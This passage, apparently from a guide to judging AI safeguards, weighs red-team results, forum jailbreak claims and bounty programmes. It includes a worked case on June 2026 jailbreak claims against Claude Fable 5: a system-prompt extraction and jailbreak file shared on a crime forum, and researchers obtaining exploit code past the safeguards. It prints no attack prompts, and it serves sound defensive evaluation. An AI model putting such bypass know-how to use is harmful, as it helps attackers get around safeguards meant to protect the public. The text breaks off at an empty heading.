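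Moonshot's stated aim, however, was to avoid extending what freely available models can do. It succeeded on this test, because the released model scored below one that attackers could already get. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have raised the best score among freely available models from 85.7 to 90.5 per cent. K3.1 Pro might still help attackers with some tasks that DeepSeek's model can't solve, which an average score wouldn't show. Moonshot also can't recall the model if somebody trains the missing skills back into it.

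### How the open-weight gap sets a safeguard's value

The further open-weight models lag behind guarded ones, the more an attacker loses by switching. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag on the day each major open-weight model's weights became public, counting the days since a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Several other flagship releases also lagged by roughly two to six months.

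Other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete, and reports an average lag of about four months on an index from the research group Epoch AI.

The earlier example shows what these gaps could mean for a safeguard. Suppose the success rate with the best available model rises by five percentage points a month, and that open-weight models follow the same path after a delay. Model A succeeds half the time, and the same 45 attempts move to an open-weight model:

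| Lag | Success rate with the substitute | Expected successes after the safeguard | Reduction from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 42.5 | 15% |
| 2 months | 40% | 38 | 24% |
| 4 months | 30% | 33.5 | 33% |
| 6 months | 20% | 29 | 42% |

With no lag, the safeguard's only benefit comes from the 15 attempts that disappeared. A six-month lag nearly triples the number of successes the safeguard prevents. The table probably understates the value of a long lag, because fewer attackers would move to a much weaker model.

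A safeguard on one model also becomes less useful over time. By this general measure, keeping attackers away from Fable 5.1 kept them from using a model that capable for about two months, until they could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the provider guards each new model equally well, attackers stay a few months behind, and defenders can use the stronger model during those months to find and fix flaws. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so defenders with early access could have a longer head start than his figures suggest.

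A general index may be a poor guide to the gap for a specific kind of misuse. A 2026 commentary in Lawfare describes an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, an earlier open model, was competitive with leading proprietary models on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A safeguard against routine attacks might therefore have been worth very little then, while one against the discovery of new flaws was worth considerably more. Investigators should measure the gap on the tasks the safeguard is meant to block, and repeat the measurement whenever a stronger open-weight model comes out.

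## Weighing community evidence against laboratory red-team results

Forums and threat reports show what attackers have tried, or say they have tried. They can't show how a safeguard would hold up against someone more skilled than the attackers in the sample. Red teams test that directly, but an expert's success in a laboratory doesn't mean criminals will repeat it. Anyone judging a safeguard needs a way to combine the two kinds of evidence, especially when they seem to conflict.

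### What each source measures

A red team measures what a skilled attacker can do in a given time, while a community shows what ordinary attackers bother to do. The sources differ in other ways too:

| | Red team | Adversary community |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Experts | Mostly beginners and hobbyists, plus some experts who may keep quiet |
| Effort | Known, in hours or computing costs | Unknown, but spread over many people |
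| Motive | Testers work to find weaknesses | Members want money, status or fun |
| Access | Sometimes better than a customer's | The public product, with its bans and the ways round them |
| Harms covered | Those the tester fears most, such as biological weapons | Those that pay or entertain, such as fraud and sexual images |
| Ground truth | Logged attempts, including failures, with graded answers | Posts, mostly about successes and often without proof |
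| Timing | Often a short test of one version, sometimes before release | Continuous, but starting at release and slow to reveal private methods |

We can't work out how long a community will take to find a jailbreak from how long a red team took. Suppose an expert needs seven hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and a typical forum member works at a hundredth of that speed. If 1,000 members each spend an hour on the problem, they do the equivalent of ten expert hours. That gives them about a 76 per cent chance of finding at least one jailbreak, if discoveries arrive at random. But if the task needs knowledge that no member has, they will find nothing in 1,000 hours.

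Red teams also differ in when they test. OpenAI describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of its biological safeguards as an ongoing collaboration that isn't tied to any one launch. Results from ongoing testing go out of date more slowly than results from a single pre-release test.

### What red teams have found

The Institute, known as AISI, has tested safeguards with several leading companies. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, which matches Davies's account of the red team's record. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

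Every system has failed, so the useful result is how much work it took to break each one. AISI compared two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that made the first model answer requests about biological misuse. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric", and it depends heavily on who is attacking and what they already know, but a roughly fortyfold difference is too large to dismiss as luck.

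AISI found much less progress outside biology. Even within one category of misuse, models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. An investigator therefore can't assume that a provider's newest model has its strongest safeguards.

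Some later evidence suggests stronger protection against hacking requests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, compared with the ten minutes Davies had given for categories outside biology. The comparison is only suggestive because the models were different and the standards of success may have been too.

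The finding of tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models comes from the nonprofit FAR.AI. In Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the researchers describe how they broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that experts had put together. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one area. These are the results from July 2026:

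| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided ones | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Expertise greatly raised the share of combinations that worked on the two weaker models, from 6 to 77 per cent on Grok and from 2 to 46 per cent on Gemini. But the experts mostly did better in areas where random search had already done well. Random testing without experts may therefore be enough to show where a model is weakest, though this pattern comes from only two models.

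*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, explains that the dollar figures measure how hard it is for an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit to find a jailbreak, not what anyone would pay for one. A forum member without the toolkit might spend much more than $58, or might copy a working jailbreak for free.

The zero results also don't rule out many undiscovered jailbreaks. If the 1,000 random combinations were a fair sample, finding none means, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the 100 million possible combinations are universal jailbreaks, which still allows for up to about 300,000. AI Frontiers reports that somebody found a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

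Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target model's responses. AISI works on such attacks, and in February 2026 it announced an automated one that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This difference in methods probably partly explains why AISI has broken everything it tested while FAR.AI found two models that withstood its attacks.

FAR.AI's test isn't fully independent of community evidence, because some of the methods it built on came from forums, chat servers and social media. The researchers mostly adapted these methods instead of copying exact prompts, because they expected providers to have patched the widely shared ones. That expectation fits the forum members' complaints that jailbreaks last only a few days. The idea behind a blocked prompt can still work in a different form, so an investigator who tests only the exact prompts from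 a forum may overestimate the safeguard.

A model can also have no known universal jailbreak and still produce many harmful answers. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated test of Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests, in which a panel of three AI judges re-examined every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, but the researchers found more remaining weaknesses than overall averages suggest. An attack that worked on 2 per cent of those requests would yield about 157 harmful answers and still fall far short of FAR.AI's 75 per cent threshold. Such an attack might be enough for someone who needs one particular answer, but not for someone who needs help throughout a long project.

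### What a provider's own tests add

The most recent large set of tests is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Four private red-teaming organisations tested the model and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A qualifying jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies prohibit, and OpenAI also checked how much it reduced the model's ability to do the task. A forum member who gets one prohibited paragraph out of Astra hasn't necessarily contradicted this result.

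OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that made Astra help develop exploits, and the company then added protections against them. OpenAI's testers could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which ordinary attackers can't see. One part of the automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on Astra, not counting the models that carried out the attacks. The outside testers had less access than OpenAI's staff but more than customers, because OpenAI told them which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt.

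If red-team testers who can see why each attack failed still can't find one that works, outsiders will probably struggle too. If the testers do succeed, their extra access may have helped, so someone has to repeat the attack from an ordinary account before concluding that a criminal could have found it.

The system card also shows how much the result depends on which layers the testers attack. OpenAI used AI attackers to write jailbreak prompts, then tried them on each model without the classifiers and other safeguards used in the public product. On high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8 per cent and Astra 97.3 per cent. OpenAI points out that the prompts were designed to beat earlier models, so this gap exaggerates the difference in normal use. GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the two models that withstood the attacks in FAR.AI's test. Its classifiers may have stopped attacks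 there that the model itself would have answered, or OpenAI's attackers may have been better than FAR.AI's. Quoting either result alone would give a misleading picture of the model's safeguards.

### How bounties and confidentiality hide findings

A bounty programme pays outsiders to report jailbreaks. By Schechter's reasoning, an unclaimed reward could show how hard jailbreaks are to find, but in practice the public learns little from these programmes.

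According to AI Frontiers, in August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic had a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade based on criteria they couldn't see. Anthropic's terms prohibited participants from revealing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication. It was also unclear whether a researcher could tell a second company that the same jailbreak worked on its model.

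Temporary secrecy is sensible because publishing a working jailbreak before the provider has fixed it would help criminals. But a permanent ban on disclosure also prevents outsiders from learning how many jailbreaks people found, how serious they were or how quickly the provider fixed them. OpenAI's framework lists the time to patch a known jailbreak as evidence about its monitoring, yet its bounty participants are not allowed to disclose the information that outsiders would need to check that time. In traditional cybersecurity, researchers usually agreed to wait a few months and then published.

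Confidentiality agreements also affect who takes part. Many comments on Hacker News, a technology discussion site, criticised the one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty. One person with relevant interests wrote that signing it was "a lot to ask". If skilled people stay away, an unclaimed reward is weaker evidence that the safeguards work. AI Frontiers reports that many jailbreakers publish on X instead, so these agreements can push some findings into public view while hiding others.

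Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) offer even less, because they exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the article, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. If a provider may never have read a red-team finding, an investigator has no reason to expect a fix and should keep testing for the jailbreak.

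Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and his co-author Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, would like other companies to do the same, and an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them, and publish figures on how common jailbreaks are and how long they take to fix. Gleave has an interest in this because FAR.AI earns money by testing models, but anyone can check the programme terms that he and Barton-Cooper quote.

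When a provider announces that its bounty found no universal jailbreak, an investigator should ask how many people took part, how long they had, what the reward was and what counted as a success. A month-long bounty with 20 participants and one that ran all year with 2,000 could produce the same announcement. A jailbreak that is reported and kept secret may still circulate, because someone else may find it independently.

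### The likelihood ratio

To decide how much an observation should change a belief, an investigator can compare how likely it would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false. This comparison is the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(observation if the claim is true) / P(observation if the claim is false)

The odds after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. The observation supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and leaves the odds unchanged if the ratio is 1.

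Take the claim that no universal jailbreak for a certain model is in circulation. An investigator starts with odds of 3 to 1 that this is true, or 75 per cent. They then search the forums. All the inputs here are illustrative:

| Observation | Probability if none is circulating | Probability if one is | Likelihood ratio | New odds that none is circulating | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
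| Silence | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.58 | 4.75 to 1 | 83% |
| An unverified claim | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 2.67 to 1 | 73% |
| A verified working post | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.075 to 1 | 7% |

"Silence" means that the search finds no prompt that appears to work, though it may still find boasts. Silence and an unverified claim can therefore both be likely. Boasts appear whether or not anyone has a jailbreak, so one more hardly changes the odds that someone has one. A verified post has a small chance of appearing even when no universal jailbreak is circulating, because the investigator may have graded the answers wrongly or mistaken a narrow jailbreak for a universal one.

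Silence doesn't help much here because the investigator thinks there's a 60 per cent chance of missing a jailbreak that is circulating. Even if silence were certain when no jailbreak existed, it would raise the probability that there is none to only 83 per cent. Better coverage of private channels would help more. If it cut the chance of missing a jailbreak to 30 per cent, silence would raise that probability to 90 per cent. If the chance of missing one were 90 per cent, silence would raise the probability to only 76 per cent.

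The other results depend on their inputs too. Suppose a forum bans members who post false claims, so that an unverified claim has only a 20 per cent chance of appearing when no jailbreak is circulating. One claim then lowers the probability that none is circulating from 75 to 40 per cent. Careless testing makes a verified post weaker evidence, so it is worth grading the answers properly. If the chance of a false "verified" result is 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent, a verified post lowers the probability to 43 per cent instead of 7 per cent.

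People who start with different odds will also finish with different ones:

| Probability before searching | After silence | After an unverified claim | After a verified post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 47% | 2% |
| 75% | 83% | 73% | 7% |
| 90% | 93% | 89% | 18% |

When no one on a forum has posted about bypassing a safeguard, or someone has only boasted of it, people still disagree about the safeguard almost as much as before. They disagree much less once a post has been verified, so testing one promising prompt is usually a better use of time than collecting 50 more opinions.

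Red-team results can help to set the starting odds. For a universal jailbreak to circulate, one must exist, somebody outside the provider and its testers must find it, and that person must share it:

P(circulating) = P(exists) × P(an outsider finds it) × P(they share it)

AISI's record is a reason to treat the first probability as close to 1. If the other two are 0.5 each, the chance that a jailbreak is circulating is 25 per cent, which gives the starting odds of 3 to 1 against. Suppose a red team then breaks the model in ten minutes, and the investigator raises the chance that an outsider finds a jailbreak from 0.5 to 0.95. The probability that none is circulating falls to about 53 per cent before anyone searches a forum, and finding no jailbreak there raises it only to about 64 per cent.

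### Why ten reposts are not ten observations

An investigator can multiply likelihood ratios only when each observation adds independent information. Suppose ten accounts claim to have a universal jailbreak. If the investigator counted each claim separately, they would multiply the odds that no such jailbreak is circulating by 0.89 ten times, and the probability would fall from 75 to 48 per cent. But if one person wrote the claim and nine copied it without trying anything, the ten posts count as one observation, and the probability should fall only to 73 per cent.

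For the second post, the ratio has to take the first into account:

P(second post if the claim is true, given the first) / P(second post if the claim is false, given the first)

Some people repost anything exciting, whether or not the jailbreak works, so their reposts aren't evidence that it does (the likelihood ratio is 1). A repost is some evidence if the person tested the prompt first, particularly if they show a new result on a different task. Many copies also show that a jailbreak has become easy to find, which makes it more dangerous if it works but doesn't make it more likely to work.

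The same mistake is more tempting when searches find nothing, because searching ten forums feels thorough. An investigator who found nothing on ten forums and treated the results as independent would be 99.7 per cent confident that no universal jailbreak is circulating. But if the jailbreak belongs to a private group that posts on none of them, all ten searches will miss it for the same reason, and the right figure may be close to the 83 per cent that one search gives. Searching a different kind of place, such as an invitation-only channel, will usually add more information than searching an eleventh public forum.

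Red-team results can overlap in the same way. If three teams run the same public attack tool on a model and all fail, their results are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

### When the sources agree or disagree

If a red team and a community each have a universal jailbreak, the safeguard isn't preventing either group from misusing the model, at least on the tasks where the jailbreaks work. The investigator should first check whether the two jailbreaks are the same, because a red team that copied its jailbreak from a forum has confirmed only that it works. They should then find out whether a beginner can use the jailbreak and whether it produces better answers than a free open-weight model. After the provider announces a fix, they should test altered versions of the prompt as well as the original.

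Red teams have often broken safeguards for which no working jailbreak is visible in a community. Breaking the safeguard may take more skill or time than ordinary attackers will put in, which is a real achievement even though the experts got through. But the attackers may also have no interest in the model, or they may be keeping a jailbreak private. Repeated requests for help and complaints about failure suggest people are trying and failing. If nobody mentions the model, the silence is much less informative, and the provider's logs of blocked requests would be a better source. The investigator should also watch for anyone turning the red team's method into a simple tool, because a beginner may be able to copy in minutes a jailbreak that took an expert seven hours to find.

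A community can also appear to succeed where a red team failed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports a dispute that began this way, when a hacker claimed a jailbreak and Anthropic pointed to its extensive red-teaming. The first step is to replay the prompt on the same version of the model and check whether the safeguards were supposed to block the request. If the jailbreak works and is as broad as its author claims, the red team missed it, though this may still show that such jailbreaks are hard to find. To learn why the red team missed it, an investigator should look at the team's time limit, the harms it covered and the kinds of attack it excluded.

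The best result a safeguard can get is that neither source has found a jailbreak, but how much that means depends on how hard people tried. A model that came out last week may have a clean record because nobody has had time to break it. The two sources may also miss the same attacks, since red teams borrow ideas from forums and forum members copy published research. The next test should use a different kind of attack, preferably one that adapts to the model's responses. With Astra, for example, the four outside organisations found no qualifying jailbreak, but OpenAI found more when it searched with better access.

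### The dispute over laboratory jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues at Cambridge argue that laboratory jailbreaks are "a poor guide" to how people in the cybercrime underground adopt AI and how useful they find it. Experienced researchers in a well-funded laboratory can do things that most criminals can't, and even a method that criminals could use may not improve their business. A fraudster with a cheap, reliable script has little reason to replace it with a jailbroken chatbot that needs constant attention. The researchers compare these demonstrations to Rowhammer, a complex attack that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly reading nearby parts of it. Rowhammer exploits a real weakness, but criminals have largely ignored it.

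According to Hughes and colleagues, new kinds of attack have rarely come from the cybercrime underground, which lacks the money and research skills to develop them. If we expected every successful laboratory attack to lead to a crime wave, we'd predict far more crime waves than happen. Since AISI finds a universal jailbreak in every model, having one can't explain why criminals misuse some models more than others.

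The argument against waiting for evidence from outside the laboratory is that some harms are too serious. Hughes and colleagues themselves describe the precautionary principle, under which developers and regulators try to anticipate harms before they become widespread, though Hughes and colleagues think applying it to AI is proving problematic. If a jailbreak could help someone build a biological weapon, the first evidence outside a laboratory might be an attack. People planning one would have good reason to stay off public forums, so finding no sign of it there would provide little reassurance.

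According to AI Frontiers, the terrorist group Boko Haram is reportedly training members to jailbreak models for help with troubleshooting weapons, designing explosives and planning attacks. A sample of English-language crime forums would probably have missed this. The article doesn't establish that the jailbreaks worked or that the answers helped, so it is better evidence that dangerous groups are interested in jailbreaks than that safeguards have failed to stop the group.

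The Cambridge argument also doesn't extend to states or serious organised crime groups, which the study didn't cover. Hughes and colleagues themselves say that criminals are good at adapting other people's inventions. A jailbreak that only an expert can use may have no effect on crime this year, but could spread quickly once somebody packages it for others. Laboratory results can give providers time to act before that happens.

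Time matters because safeguards may only delay misuse. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between learning that a capability is coming and the point when malicious people can practically use it. In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag of recent open-weight models on cyber tasks at four to seven months. If a provider waits for forum evidence before fixing a jailbreak, much of that period may already have passed.

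For common, low-value crime, the Cambridge researchers are right to give more weight to community evidence. A red team can show that a model will write a scam email, but only evidence about actual fraudsters can show whether they find such emails useful. For rare catastrophes, laboratory evidence deserves more weight, because the alternative is to wait for a disaster. Serious hacking falls between the two, because it happens often enough to leave traces but the most capable groups are good at hiding.

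Forum and laboratory findings partly agree. Forum members began complaining in late 2024 that jailbreaks were becoming harder to find, and AISI found that attacks took much longer on a model released in 2025 than on one released in 2024. Both findings could reflect stronger safeguards. But AISI was testing biological misuse, whereas forum members mostly wanted help with hacking and fraud, where AISI saw much less progress. The complaints may therefore reflect faster patching of public prompts more than the improvements AISI measured.

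FAR.AI's results offer a better test of whether laboratory findings predict what ordinary attackers do. If the findings are predictive, forum posts from July 2026 should contain more working jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro than for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, after allowing for how often members discuss each model. Members refused by GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 should also be recommending the other two models. If neither pattern appears, the Cambridge researchers' criticism will look stronger, at least for the kinds of crime that people discuss on those forums.

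## A worked case: the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak claims of June 2026

Claude Fable 5 had been on general release for three days in June 2026 when the US government stepped in over an alleged jailbreak. The evidence by then included a long red-team record, a set of screenshots on X, a jailbreak file on a crime forum, and a report by Amazon researchers that few people had read. These sources bear on different claims, and some are much better evidence than others, but much of the public argument treated them all as evidence on the single question of whether somebody had "jailbroken Fable".

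### The launch and the red-team record

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of vetted security organisations, and Fable 5 went to the public. A detector screens all of Fable 5's traffic and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, which helps decide whether to block the exchange. If the exchange is blocked, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces.

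Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that an outside bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Details in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) make this result less impressive. About 1,000 hours went into a public contest that tested Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5. Contestants made roughly 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each for a single, fairly simple task. A private contest on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none successful, but that is only 20 hours of work at the public contest's rate of about 100 attempts an hour. Anthropic also acknowledges that contestants couldn't automate attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block.

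The most informative test came from AISI, which attacked the launch version of the safeguards. Within a few hours, its red team found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, including how to find and exploit vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. AISI described the results as interim and warned against using the times to compare Fable 5 with other models.

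Other testers had less success. Trajectory Labs, a private testing firm, exploited a Firefox vulnerability using Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards, but needed five days to adapt its method to the launch version. An unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 with single requests for hacking help, and the model complied with none.

These results are good evidence that a novice couldn't just copy a well-known prompt, and that experts needed days to get partway through a long attack. They also show that a bypass existed on launch day. The launch post reported that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks so far" and that AISI had made progress towards one. Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* claimed that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, without limiting this to long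 tasks. The limitation matters because AISI's jailbreak for single questions may have been quite broad.

### Pliny's screenshots

Shortly after the launch, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents to get useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny offered as evidence screenshots and what they presented as the model's system prompt.

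Anthropic replied that Pliny had got the model to answer requests it would normally refuse, which is possible with nearly every language model, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. It also said that some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest were general information that was already public. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got dangerous material past the safeguards.

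Both accounts could be largely true. Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model, so a manipulative script or propaganda can be a real failure of refusal training without being a failure of the classifiers. Some outputs could also have come from other models without Pliny being dishonest. Opus 4.8 answers when a classifier blocks Fable 5, and a method that uses several agents may involve other models too. Anyone replaying a Fable 5 jailbreak therefore has to record which model produced each answer.

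However, only Anthropic could check its logs, and it was judging its own product when it concluded that the answers gave no meaningful help. Pliny's record makes the claim more credible than one from an unknown account, but a screenshot can't show whether an answer would help an attacker.

### The file on ReHub

*Flash Report*, from the threat intelligence vendor ZeroFox, describes a 10 June post on the dark-web forum ReHub. In it, a Russian-speaking member claimed to have extracted Fable 5's system prompt and used weaknesses in it to get around restrictions on information security. The member shared a demonstration, an explanation and the complete jailbreak file. Other members could therefore try the jailbreak themselves, which most boasts don't allow.

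ZeroFox doesn't report trying the file, and notes that it can't always verify the information it relies on. The ReHub member may also have adapted Pliny's material, since both posts appeared within days of the launch and featured an extracted system prompt. On another forum, Exploit, somebody asked whether anyone had tested "the jailbreak" yet, which suggests that people were already discussing a particular one. The question shows interest, and perhaps doubt, but it doesn't show that the jailbreak worked.

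ZeroFox found no offers of a Fable 5 or Mythos 5 jailbreak on Telegram, although it did find a seller who claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, including Opus 4.8. That seller posted on 8 June, the day before Fable 5 came out, so the model's absence from the list isn't evidence that it was hard to jailbreak. The lack of offers from other sellers isn't much more informative. ZeroFox's search ended on 16 June, more than three days after customers lost access to Fable 5, and hardly anyone would pay for a jailbreak of a model they couldn't use.

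### Amazon's report and the directive

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report describing its researchers getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to keep quiet. This makes it less likely that Amazon invented the problem, but doesn't show how serious it was.

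Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that in a call at 1 p.m. the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down and was told no details of the threat. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow.

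That evening the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. The software developer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the first failure came at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time (Willison, 2026). A dated log like this is useful for checking later claims, because an ordinary customer couldn't have jailbroken Fable 5 between that night and 1 July.

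The best outside description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. Anthropic showed her a copy and, she says, did not pay her. According to her account, which Willison quotes, the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but fixed it when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes.

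Moussouris thinks the model did what it should. Defenders need to find flaws, fix them and check the fixes, and she argues that removing this ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic said in a statement on 12 June that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris and Anthropic could be describing the same output, since a script that proves a repair works may have to attempt the attack that the repair is meant to stop. But the exploit code is harder to dismiss than finding flaws that other tools can find. Under the categories that Anthropic published in July, finding such flaws is low-risk, while developing exploits is a high-risk use that the classifiers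 should block.

### Comparing the evidence

The sources differ most in whether anyone had reproduced the result and whether it gave an attacker anything new:

| Source | Claim it bears on | Reproduced? | Uplift | Breadth | Could others obtain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | How much work a bypass takes | No second team reported | Not measured | Single hacking questions, and parts of longer tasks | Method not published |
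| Pliny's post | Whether any bypass exists | No, and Anthropic disputes it | None, according to Anthropic | Several subjects, according to Pliny | Screenshots were public |
| ReHub file | Whether criminals can get a bypass | No test reported by ZeroFox | Unknown | Information security, according to the poster | Yes, forum members could |
| Amazon's report | Whether a bypass exists and what it adds | Yes, Anthropic confirmed it | None on the flaws tested | Narrow | Yes, once the press had described it |

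The ReHub file is the only item that directly concerns what ordinary criminals could get, but it is also the least tested. Like other unverified claims, it has a likelihood ratio close to 1 without a replay. A successful replay would have made it the most important evidence of the week, but there was little time to run one on the original system, because Fable 5 went offline two days after the post and came back with a different classifier.

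AISI's finding was more serious than anything Pliny's screenshots established, and probably more serious than Amazon's, because it covered questions about exploitation in general. Anthropic had published it in its own documents on launch day, three days before the directive, but it attracted far less attention than the other claims.

### Did Amazon's method add anything?

During the review, Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weakest, could produce the same exploit demonstration. By this measure the bypass provided no capability gain, which alone would put it at the bottom of the draft severity scale.

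The comparison is convincing about what Amazon's researchers obtained, but less so about what their method could obtain, because the test used known and planted flaws that weaker models could also find. On flaws this easy, a jailbreak that released all of Mythos 5's hacking ability would score no better than one that released none.

The Firefox exploit test in the system card would have been a harder test of Amazon's method. Mythos 5 without safeguards wrote a working exploit in 88.4 per cent of attempts, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8 per cent. If Fable 5 had scored near the higher figure under Amazon's method, that would have shown that the method exposed the ability the safeguards were meant to contain, whereas a score near the lower figure would have shown that it gave attackers little more than Opus 4.8 did. Anthropic writes that the method exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but neither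 its statement nor its later post gives such a result.

This gap is the best argument for the government's side. An official told Axios that the administration didn't treat other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, any way past Fable 5's safeguards matters because of the abilities behind them, even if the first output is trivial. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access.

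The argument is a reasonable case for testing the method urgently, but if it justified withdrawing one model, it would justify withdrawing all of them, because researchers can find some narrow bypass in every model. A narrow bypass also doesn't always lead to a broader one. Anthropic had said from the start that it expected narrow jailbreaks and was relying on several layers of safeguards to contain them.

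### The review and the return

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The model may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but Anthropic says it is not enough to help an attacker.

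That figure is for one technique, so it is weak evidence about variations on it and no evidence about AISI's jailbreak. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This would be expected if Moussouris's argument is right, since Amazon's researchers had made a request that ordinary programmers make every day.

It's also unclear how much the fix hinders an attacker. When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it, and Anthropic had just reported that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, the attacker gets much the same help. The fix would be more useful if the attacker's method also worked on difficult targets, where Fable 5's underlying abilities far exceed Opus 4.8's.

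Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so it had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it omits the hours spent testing, the task list and the success rate. It deserves more weight than Anthropic's own opinion but less than a published test.

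### The critics' case

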